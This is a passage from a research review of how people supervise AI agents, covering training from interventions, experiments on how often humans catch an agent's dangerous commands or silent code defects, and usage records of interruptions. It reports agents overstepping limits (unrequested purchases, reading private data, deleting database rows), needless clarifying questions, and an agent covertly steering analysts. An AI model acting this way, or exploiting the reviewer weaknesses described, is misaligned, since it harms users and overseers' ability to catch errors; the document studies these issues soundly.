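The predicted positions matter because a good driver intervenes early. Without them, the agent would learn what to do while the road ahead is still clear but not just before a crash. The method assumes that the same correction would still be right a few steps later, which becomes less likely the further ahead it predicts. Four steps worked best for the car. With two, the agent learned too little about dangerous positions, and with many more, the labels became unreliable.

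The researchers compared the methods by running each for 10,000 steps with a real person supervising. They also trained an agent just to copy 20,000 steps of human driving.

| Method | Steps the person drove | Success rate in new test environments |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive preference learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| Proxy value propagation, which learns the value of actions from takeovers | 4,900 | 46% |
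| Thrifty-DAgger, in which the agent decides when to ask for help | 3,200 | 45% |
| Intervention weighted regression, which copies the person's corrections | 5,200 | 23% |
| Copying demonstrations | 20,000 | 0% |

The human driver succeeded 95% of the time, and training with the new method took only 12 minutes. The table shows only the steps that the person drove, but with the new method the person also had to watch the other 7,100. Thrifty-DAgger signals when the person should take over, so its 3,200 human-driven steps may have required less attention than the new method's 2,900.

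In a separate test, a program took the person's place. The full method, which learned from both the expert's driving and the preference pairs, succeeded 81% of the time. The success rate was 42% when the agent only copied the driving and 4% when it learned only from the pairs.

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a real robot arm, which a person could override with a six-way controller. Whenever the person did so, the software stored both the person's action and the one the robot had proposed. The robot also received a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

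Old corrections become less useful as the robot improves, so the method gives each one a changing weight. It trains a gate, a number between 0 and 1 for each situation s, towards

$$g(s) = \sigma\big(Q(s, a_{\text{human}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{robot}})\big)$$

where Q is the estimated long-run reward, a_human is the person's correction, and a_robot is what the robot would do in that situation now. If the correction is still much better, the gate is close to 1. If the robot has caught up, it falls to 0.5, and it goes lower if the robot now does better than the person did. In situations where nobody intervened, training pushes the gate towards 0. The robot then adjusts its action towards the correction and away from the rejected action, by an amount that depends on the gate.

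The researchers compared the method with several others and then tested each robot without human help:

| Task | OHP-RL | SILRI (imitates corrections while also learning from the reward) | HIL-SERL (treats corrections as extra experience) | HG-DAgger (only imitates corrections) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell from above | 100% | 100% | 98% | 64% |
| Push a ball | 70% | 46% | 36% | 26% |
| Move a sandbag | 68% | 66% | 16% | 12% |

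OHP-RL was clearly better only at pushing the ball. SILRI matched it on the bell task and came within two points on the sandbag task. People intervened less and less as training with OHP-RL went on, and on the bell task they intervened less than with the other methods throughout. Mo and colleagues report the rate of intervention over time, not hours of work, so the saving in wages is unclear.

The gap between SILRI and OHP-RL widened when people gave cruder corrections. In one version of the sandbag task, the person only moved the arm out of danger and did not guide it towards the goal. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. A plain "No" to a software agent's email also gives no guidance towards the goal.

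OHP-RL also needed the task reward. Without it, the robot pressed the bell successfully only 34% of the time. The simulated car likewise needed examples of driving to copy. In both experiments, preferences drawn from interventions worked well only when combined with another source of training.

### Turning live scores into comparisons

People can also rate an agent while they watch it, without blocking or steering it. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) studied how to keep training agents after the person giving these ratings had left. They used recordings of 50 people rating agents in three simple video games. Each person adjusted a rating between −1 and 1 for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes each in a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. The agents learned from the ratings as they played.

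People's standards change, which complicates the obvious method of training a model to predict their ratings. Someone may praise an agent for wandering around the map at first, then mark it down for the same behaviour five minutes later, when they expect it to find the treasure. Ji and Chen found that the same person often rated similar behaviour very differently.

To solve this, they compared only moments that were close together. They took ten consecutive clips, covering five seconds, and paired each clip with every other, which gives 45 pairs. If the two ratings differed by less than 5% of the full range, the pair counted as a tie. Otherwise, the clip with the higher rating counted as preferred. They then trained a reward model on the pairs in the usual way and let the agent practise for another 15 minutes in the bowling game or 50 minutes in the others.

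Comparisons worked better than predicted ratings in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests. When it came from all 50 people, comparisons did slightly worse than predicted ratings in the treasure hunt. Both methods used the same human feedback, so the difference came from how the researchers processed it. Comparisons removed the drift in people's standards but could not correct careless ratings.

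Ji and Chen therefore had the 50 reward models vote on each pair and trained a final model on the share of votes. This gave the best results in every game, and in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek it beat a reward that experts had designed by hand. But it took more than eight hours of human time, in fifty ten-minute sessions, compared with ten minutes for an agent trained on one person's ratings.

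### Guiding language-model agents for days

The agents in these experiments act many times a second and finish quickly. A language-model agent that does research may work on one task for days, and no one can watch it all that time. *Interaction As Intelligence Part2* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents APOLLO, a system that lets people guide such an agent when they have time.

The experiment used 18 AI research tasks, such as finding translation data and using it to train a model. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, was the agent, and two annotators checked on it whenever they thought it useful. They might check every ten minutes while the agent was writing a training program, every six hours while the program ran, and not at all while they slept. The agent saw their messages only after finishing its current step, alongside that step's result. This let a person guide an agent for over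 30 hours.

The researchers asked the annotators for reusable advice. If the agent had trouble with a settings file, for example, an annotator would point it to the software's instructions and explain how to use them, instead of supplying the finished file.

Fu and colleagues then trained GLM-4.5, an open model, on the agent's actions. They left out bad ones, so that the model would not learn to repeat them. Fixed rules removed actions that had produced an error, and a language model removed actions that went against the annotators' advice. They tested the result on 20 other research tasks:

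| Training | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9 |
| Runs without human advice | 12.7 |
| Runs with advice, including bad actions | 18.5 |
| Runs with advice, without bad actions | 21.9 |

Human advice accounted for most of the improvement. The full version scored 73% higher than the version without advice, although the paper's abstract gives the difference as 28%. The trained model came close to the score of Claude, the model it had learned from, which scored 24.0.

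The trained model also persisted longer. On one task, the original GLM-4.5 waited 30 or 60 seconds at a time and stopped waiting for a program that was still loading, while the trained model waited for it to finish. The two had similar scores after four hours of work, but the trained model kept improving until the sixteenth hour.

With only 20 test tasks, a single result can make a large difference. On one task the score rose from 22.9 to 75.7, which accounts for about a quarter of the total gain over the untrained model. The method suits work in which mistakes develop slowly and are easy to repair. An annotator who checks in every six hours can save an agent from wasting a day of computing, but can't stop an email that the agent sends between checks.

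### Interventions as clues to what went wrong

Sometimes a person has to step in because the agent is too cautious. For example, if the company has only one Anna, an assistant that asks "Which Anna?" wastes the manager's time. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied this fault in five families of language models. They gave each model a list of three items and a short request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam. Four of the models asked an unnecessary question on 84% to 90% of clear requests, and Microsoft's Phi-4 did so on 36%.

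A program with access to the right answer replaced the human supervisor and marked every unnecessary question as an intervention. People who judged a sample without seeing the program's labels agreed closely with them. The researchers then used the marked cases to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the model is about to ask a question. They shifted the activity in the direction the probe had found, at one layer and just before the model answered. This made the model act instead of asking in 72% to 100% of the cases where it had asked unnecessarily.

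A second probe showed that, in four of the five model families, the model's internal activity already indicated that the request was clear. Training these models to recognise ambiguity better would therefore have been the wrong remedy. Phi-4 was the only family in which unnecessary questions accompanied signs of real uncertainty. Neither preference labels nor the intervention record could have revealed this difference without an examination of the models' internal activity.

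In a further test on a small Qwen model, the researchers applied the shift only when the probes indicated that the request was clear and that the model was about to ask a question. Across three runs, failures in 200 tasks fell from 86–95 to 16–24. A written instruction not to ask unnecessary questions made the results slightly worse. However, the shift also led the model to act without asking on a few more ambiguous requests, such as one to email "Anna" in an office with two Annas.

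Ordinary training on the corrections often worked as well. In the four model families other than Qwen, the trained models passed all the researchers' tests in nine runs out of ten. In all three runs with Qwen, the training made the model skip too many of the questions it should have asked. A developer who trains on interventions against needless questions should also test whether the model still asks the necessary ones. The study used tiny tasks and a supervisor that never got tired, so records of human interventions would probably give messier results.

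### What an equal test would need

None of these studies compared training the same system on labels given afterwards with training it on live interventions, using equal human time for each. The robot and driving experiments compared different ways of using interventions. Fu and colleagues compared human advice with no advice, and Ji and Chen compared two uses of the same ratings.

Pong is the closest these experiments come to a shared task. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons, which took about five hours, and Saunders and colleagues used about four hours of blocking. The comparisons had to teach the agent the whole game, while the blocking only had to keep it out of one area of the screen, so the results can't show which method makes better use of people's time. They do show that labels can convey a goal that nobody has written down and that blocking can prevent harm while the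 agent is still learning.

Whether a system learns more from an hour of labelling or an hour of intervention probably depends on how often it makes mistakes. In the driving experiment, the person was in control for 29% of the steps, so an hour of supervision produced plenty of corrections. Suppose instead that an office assistant makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 actions and that a reviewer spends ten seconds checking each action. Collecting 120 examples would take about 333 hours. If the developer could find 120 such mistakes in old transcripts, a labeller who spent a minute on each could compare them with better versions in two hours. A system should therefore learn more per hour from interventions when it is new and makes frequent mistakes, and more from labels when its mistakes are rare but easy to search for.

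A fair experiment would have to count the hours people spend watching as well as correcting, and the harm done during training.

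## Experiments on people supervising agents live

In most of the training experiments, the supervisor was a researcher, an annotator or a program with access to the right answer. Several experiments from 2026 instead measured how often users and professionals caught an agent's mistakes. The rates ranged from about 5% to 75%, depending on the mistake, the person and what else the person was doing.

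### One dangerous command in each session

Before Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code, it compared its automated reviewer with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The tester could approve or refuse it as usual, and approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The automated reviewer judged the same commands.

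| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated reviewer blocked 89%. Together they would have blocked only 89.6%, because the testers stopped just six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

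The testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as approval requests accumulate. The automated reviewer's catch rate stayed the same.

Fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failure, though. If every tester had stayed as alert as at the start, they would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The simulated reviewer in Turan's model starts out perfect, and its detection rate never drops below 20%. Real testers caught only about 17% at the start, which is below the level he assumed for an exhausted person. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people. Some of it could reflect who had long sessions, since people who approve quickly may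 get through more prompts.

The experiment has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Someone with years of work stored on the computer might read the commands more carefully. The result also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers refused harmless ones, and a reviewer that refused everything would score 100%. That is unlikely to explain the automated reviewer's success, since it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test.

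Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. Some outside evidence on the automated reviewer comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that spent two weeks testing it with artificial attacks. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, close to the 11% it missed in the experiment. Apollo did not test people, so the figure of 13.6% comes only from Anthropic's study, although Anthropic's records of real sessions also favour the automated reviewer.

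Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live computer systems themselves. That makes sense if people read more carefully when they know a mistake would be serious, but the experiment did not test whether they do.

### A simulated day with an assistant that oversteps

People did much better in an experiment from the same month. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The assistant handled email and a calendar in the morning, an airport trip in the afternoon and follow-up work in the evening. It proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's goals. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those goals.

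Participants worked with one of three designs:

- With per-action approval, the person allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a model let eight necessary actions through and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that overstepped.
- With standing rules, the person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

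| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overstepping actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The result for automated review is compatible with Anthropic's because the model in Yan's study left all blocking to people. It flagged every overstepping action, and people then approved 46% of them. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the per-action group, which reviewed everything. Most of their prompts should have been refused, yet they blocked no more than that group did. Filtering out harmless requests may not be enough to make people more careful with the rest. The prompts described each action in neutral terms, so a warning that explained why the model had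 flagged it might have helped.

Some approvals were also reasonable, because Yan counted an action as overstepping if the day's goals did not require it, even if the person was glad to have it done. In the per-action group, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Between 21% and 35% allowed each of the other six actions. Without the airport call, the group's catch rate rises from 60% to 68%.

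Standing rules gave the weakest protection because people seldom used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Both of the actions that read private data overstepped, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking any acceptable action, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for that category. When the prompts arrived, they allowed 67% of the overstepping actions.

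People strict enough to choose "never" did not get those prompts, which probably raised the approval rate among the rest. But this cannot explain the weaker protection overall, because the 40% in the table includes everything that "never" rules blocked. Setting rules may have made people feel safe enough to approve more, although Yan's data can't confirm this. Participants reported a strong sense of control with all three designs.

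Yan added some people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. The 16 people randomly assigned to that group showed the same weakness. After correction for multiple comparisons, standing rules were still reliably worse than per-action approval, but not reliably worse than automated review.

### Why the two catch rates differ

People blocked 60% of the unwanted actions in Yan's per-action group and 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. This is surprising because Anthropic used professional testers and clearly dangerous commands, but several other differences between the studies could explain it.

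Unwanted actions were far more common in Yan's study, at seven in 18, so a participant who had just refused two requests had good reason to expect a third. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session, sometimes after more than 50 other commands.

Yan's participants also had no task except judging the assistant's actions, while Anthropic's testers were there to get programming done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) identifies a basic difficulty of supervising agents, which is that users have to pursue a goal with the agent's help while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate.

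The prompts in Yan's study were easier to understand because they named the recipient, the data or the amount of money in plain language, whereas the effect of a programming command can be hidden in a few characters. Yan also asked participants eight questions beforehand about when an assistant should ask permission, so they could have guessed what the study was about.

Session length explains little, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on. The rarity of these commands and the competing work seem the most likely causes of the misses, because a professional tester should be able to recognise a clearly dangerous command when looking for one. But neither study varied these conditions separately.

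Everyday use combines features of both experiments. The office manager would see the salary email in plain language, as in Yan's study, but harmful emails are rare and she has other work to do, as in Anthropic's. Her chance of noticing the wrong Anna could be between the two catch rates or outside them.

### Confident reviewers and silent defects

A person can also study an agent's work closely and still miss a mistake. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to complete with a programming agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the supplied tests caught in another two, and had an error that the tests missed (a silent defect) in the last two. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and run the code, question the agent and make changes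 before handing in their work.

They failed to fix 43 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would reveal little about whether a defect remains.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking went wrong:

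| What the participant did | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Started the task | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this route. The largest drop-off was between checking something and checking something relevant. In one task, for example, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Telling people to check more would probably achieve little, since they nearly always checked something but needed to know what to check.

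More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The type of defect mattered more than skill, with success ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Fixing a defect also takes time, so this difference doesn't prove that slower reviewing catches more.

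Seeing a failure may briefly make people more likely to fix the next defect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect is uncertain. If it is real, it would help explain Anthropic's result, because most of its testers encountered the dangerous command after a run of harmless ones.

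Participants also improved after learning how they had done on their first three tasks. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were more often relevant and they understood the results better. Some of the gain may come from practice or from suspicion, as one participant said the feedback made him think the questions might contain a trap.

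Another study suggests that experts accept slower progress in return for better checking. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent to take a data-science test that a large American company uses for hiring. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, though they finished less. A manager who judges staff by how much they finish would discourage this kind of checking.

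### Showing people the agent's steps

One remedy is to show the reviewer what the agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this in three studies with Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that works in a web browser. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the agent with its ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had not found the price for a child and had estimated it instead. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Participants found the display repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

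The researchers then tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. People judged 39% of the wrong answers correctly with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. The list also took the most time. The comparison is only rough because each design had its own set of tasks.

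People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. The same could happen with the salary email, since "find the salary file, look up Anna, attach the file and send the email" is a sensible sequence even if the assistant picks the wrong Anna.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list to the full display and linked each item to the relevant step. Participants judged 48 answers with this design and 48 with the ordinary one. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new design, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary one. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new design and 73% with the ordinary one.

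The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came only from two fewer mistaken rejections with the new one. The new display also made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, raising their average confidence in those cases from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

The green ticks beside completed requirements may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete also got a tick. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that human oversight is meaningful only if the person can see what is happening without relying on the agent. A tick beside "recipient checked" would help the office manager much less than Bergman's address book entry, which shows that she works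 for a supplier.

### When the agent proposes an answer first

In these experiments, an attentive person could in principle have found something to object to, but a trial from October 2026 tested decisions in which neither option was wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts specialising in causal inference (the use of data to work out what caused an effect) to judge a programme that advised farmers in a fictional cooperative. The analysts had to estimate how much the programme had raised productivity, then recommend extending it to all farms or ending it.

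The analysts used Claude Code for about an hour. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions they had to make to reach their recommendation, each with two defensible options. They had to decide whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, whether to weight all farms equally or give larger producers more weight, which statistical method to use, and which farms to include.

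For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. Hidden instructions told the agent to make an honest case for its side, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip had determined that option, so independent decisions would have matched it only half the time. The 86% rate is consistent with analysts copying the agent on 72% of decisions and deciding the other 28% independently, matching it on half of those by chance.

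A coin flip also set the agent's position on the final recommendation. That position had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the agent's positions on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent can therefore influence a decision through the steps that lead to it, even if the person makes the final choice.

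Many analysts probably had no firm opinion before the agent gave one. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that more experience, greater expertise and less trust in AI did not reliably protect analysts from the agent's influence.

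The analysts left most of this influence out of their explanations of their choices. 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An organisation that asks its staff whether they relied on AI would therefore get unreliable answers.

This weakens live review even when the reviewer pays attention, because an attentive reviewer looks for errors and here there were none to find. Most of the analysts would presumably have approved the opposite choices if the coins had landed the other way, so their approval is weak evidence that they would have made the same choices alone. It is also poor training data, because a developer who treats the approved option as the person's preference would partly be training the model on its own suggestions.

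Similarly, the assistant might propose sending the salary file as an attachment and give good reasons. The manager could carefully check the name, address and file but never consider sending a link that only Berg can open instead.

IT之家 reports that in the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious errors, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the typical time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. The agent prevented technical mistakes but also made many of the choices the expert was supposed to make.

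Herdağdelen and colleagues also used an agent that deliberately argued for one side, and they tested only one task, with artificial data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had two years of analysis experience or less. The researchers registered their statistical analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun.

An agent without hidden instructions still has preferences. In a separate check, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. These preferences could matter more than the random ones in the trial, which were set by coin flips and so pushed different analysts in different directions. A standard model would push all analysts the same way, so agreement among ten of them may reflect only one opinion, possibly the model's.

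Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Their trial did not test either remedy.

### What raises and lowers the catch rate

The best-supported finding is that people miss rare dangers among many routine requests, and miss more as the requests accumulate. People caught problems more often when they had no other task, when prompts described the action in plain language and when they had relevant skill. They also improved greatly after receiving feedback on errors they had missed, although practice may explain part of the improvement. Only the effect of accumulating requests comes from a large sample, and none of these studies randomly assigned people to see frequent or rare mistakes.

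Some intuitive remedies did not raise the catch rate. Clearer displays saved time, but people accepted just as many wrong answers. Filtering out harmless requests did not make people stricter with the remaining ones. Standing rules did little when people used them only to postpone the decision.

These differences in catch rate are large enough to decide whether live review is worth paying for. In the earlier cost example, reviewing every action broke even at a harm of about $735 with Anthropic's average catch rate. That break-even point would fall to about $170 with the 60% catch rate of Yan's per-action group, and rise to $2,000 with the 5% rate of Anthropic's most heavily prompted testers.

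None of the experiments followed people for weeks, tested whether a break restores attention, or put participants' own money or files at risk. They also did not test whether occasional practice alarms keep people alert, or whether people catch more problems when an automated reviewer explains why it flagged an action.

All the catch rates come from people who answered a prompt or examined finished work while the agent waited, so they don't measure how often someone watching a running agent would notice a mistake and interrupt it in time.

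## Records of how people supervise products in use

Companies and researchers have recorded how often people interrupt AI agents in real use, and why. These records cover far more people than any experiment, and the users are doing their own work with something at stake. But researchers didn't plant the agents' mistakes, so the records rarely show how many the users missed.

### From approving to interrupting

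In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how people's supervision of Claude Code changed as they gained experience. It counted interruptions per turn, where a turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that ran without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
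| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

The two increases are consistent with each other. Users who approve every action seldom need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad one at the prompt. Once they turn the prompts off, they have to interrupt instead. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise and have not necessarily stopped supervising.

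The change may have other causes. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may simply have adjusted the settings to their taste. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The figure of over 40% describes people who had reached about 750 sessions within five months of signing up, and such heavy users may have been different from the start.

Most turns leave little time to interrupt, since half last less than about 45 seconds. But the longest turns have grown longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

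Anthropic also had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. The most common were:

| Why users interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
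| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

In at least 14% of interruptions, the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, so the agent may have done nothing wrong.

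Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

Human involvement decreased as tasks became harder. On Anthropic's public API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none.

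### Corrections between turns

Interruptions are a small part of users' corrections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with programming agents from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of turns they corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported that it had failed.

A correction between turns comes after the agent has produced its output, but often before that output has any lasting effect. For example, a developer can have the agent's faulty code fixed before adding it to the project.

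The two records differ on how often the agent asks questions. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues call the difference from Anthropic's result surprising. The developers in SWE-chat work on public projects and adopted a new logging tool early, so they may not be typical. The data also runs to September 2026, several months later than Anthropic's, and the two teams may have counted questions differently.

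Frequent correction by users did not make the agent's code safe. Over the eight months of the study, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the finished code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Users objected about as often in these sessions as in others. A scanning program still found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in these sessions, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. The projects may also have differed, but users can easily miss a security flaw even if they object to visible problems such as a misplaced button.

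### Permission prompts and plans

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. In March, Anthropic had reported a rate of 93%.

Users can approve most permission prompts without being careless. If one prompt in 100 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, which suggests that they do object when they have read something and have an opinion about it. A plan appears once, in ordinary sentences, while permission prompts may appear dozens of times a day and often contain only a command. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

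The 97% also covers only the prompts that people still received, and the users least willing to read prompts had probably stopped getting many of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

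Reading everything that agents produce is becoming impractical, even for people who want to. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work.

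### Did automated review reduce harm?

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and automated review. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how serious the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live company database, for example, scored 7 for seriousness.

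Harm that the user had not explicitly requested reached at least that level in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but this doesn't show that automated review caused it.

One problem is that the percentages describe flagged sessions, not all sessions. The same gap could appear even if both methods were equally safe, as in this invented example:

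| | Manual approval | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unintended harm, all flagged | 6 | 6 |
| Harmless sessions flagged by mistake | 89 | 244 |
| Harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

This could happen if, for example, a dangerous command looked alarming in the log even though the reviewer had blocked it. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of sessions flagged under each method, so readers can't rule it out.

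The grading could also have favoured one method. With manual approval, the user has often agreed to the harmful action just before it runs, and the grading model must classify whether that counts as asking for it. If the model usually classifies approval as not asking, more of the harm in manual sessions will be labelled "unintended".

Most importantly, users chose their own method, and some reserve manual review for dangerous work. In Anthropic's customer interviews, an engineer at the software company Gusto said he checks each tool call himself when the agent works on live systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same before the agent comments on a colleague's code. Manual sessions may therefore have contained more serious harm because they involved riskier work, even if manual review was no less effective.

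Other differences could have hidden part of the benefit of automated review. Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions when review is automated, so one session may contain many more actions that could go wrong.

The result agrees with Anthropic's experiment on 1,053 testers, in which people and the automated reviewer judged identical commands. Together, the two results make it likely that automated review is safer for routine programming, but they don't show how much harm it prevents in daily use. Anthropic could measure this by randomly assigning users to human or automated review, then grading a random sample of all sessions. It could also compare the weeks before and after the default changed in August 2026, among users who had never chosen a setting.

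### Four styles of supervising a browser agent

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, studied people who could take over from a browser agent at any step. Twenty people each did ten set tasks, such as finding a flight from Phoenix to Miami, and ten of their own. The 400 sessions make up the CowCorpus dataset.

The researchers measured how often each person stepped in, how much of the work they did, when they did it, and whether they gave control back. They then used a program to sort the participants into four groups:

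| Style | When the person steps in | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent usually finishes the task |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Control passes back and forth |
| Collaborative | At selected points, and earlier | The person usually hands the task back |
| Takeover | Seldom, and usually late | The person tends to finish the task |

The researchers set the program to produce four groups, so it would have produced four from almost any data. With only 20 people, some groups must be very small. The styles are useful descriptions, but the study can't show how common each one is among the public.

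People stepped in to correct errors, to get past things the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus, and to prevent mistakes they couldn't undo. They also stepped in when they discovered a preference they had not stated. Someone who asked for toothpaste might realize they want a particular brand only after seeing the agent choose another, so more careful instructions would not prevent all such interventions.

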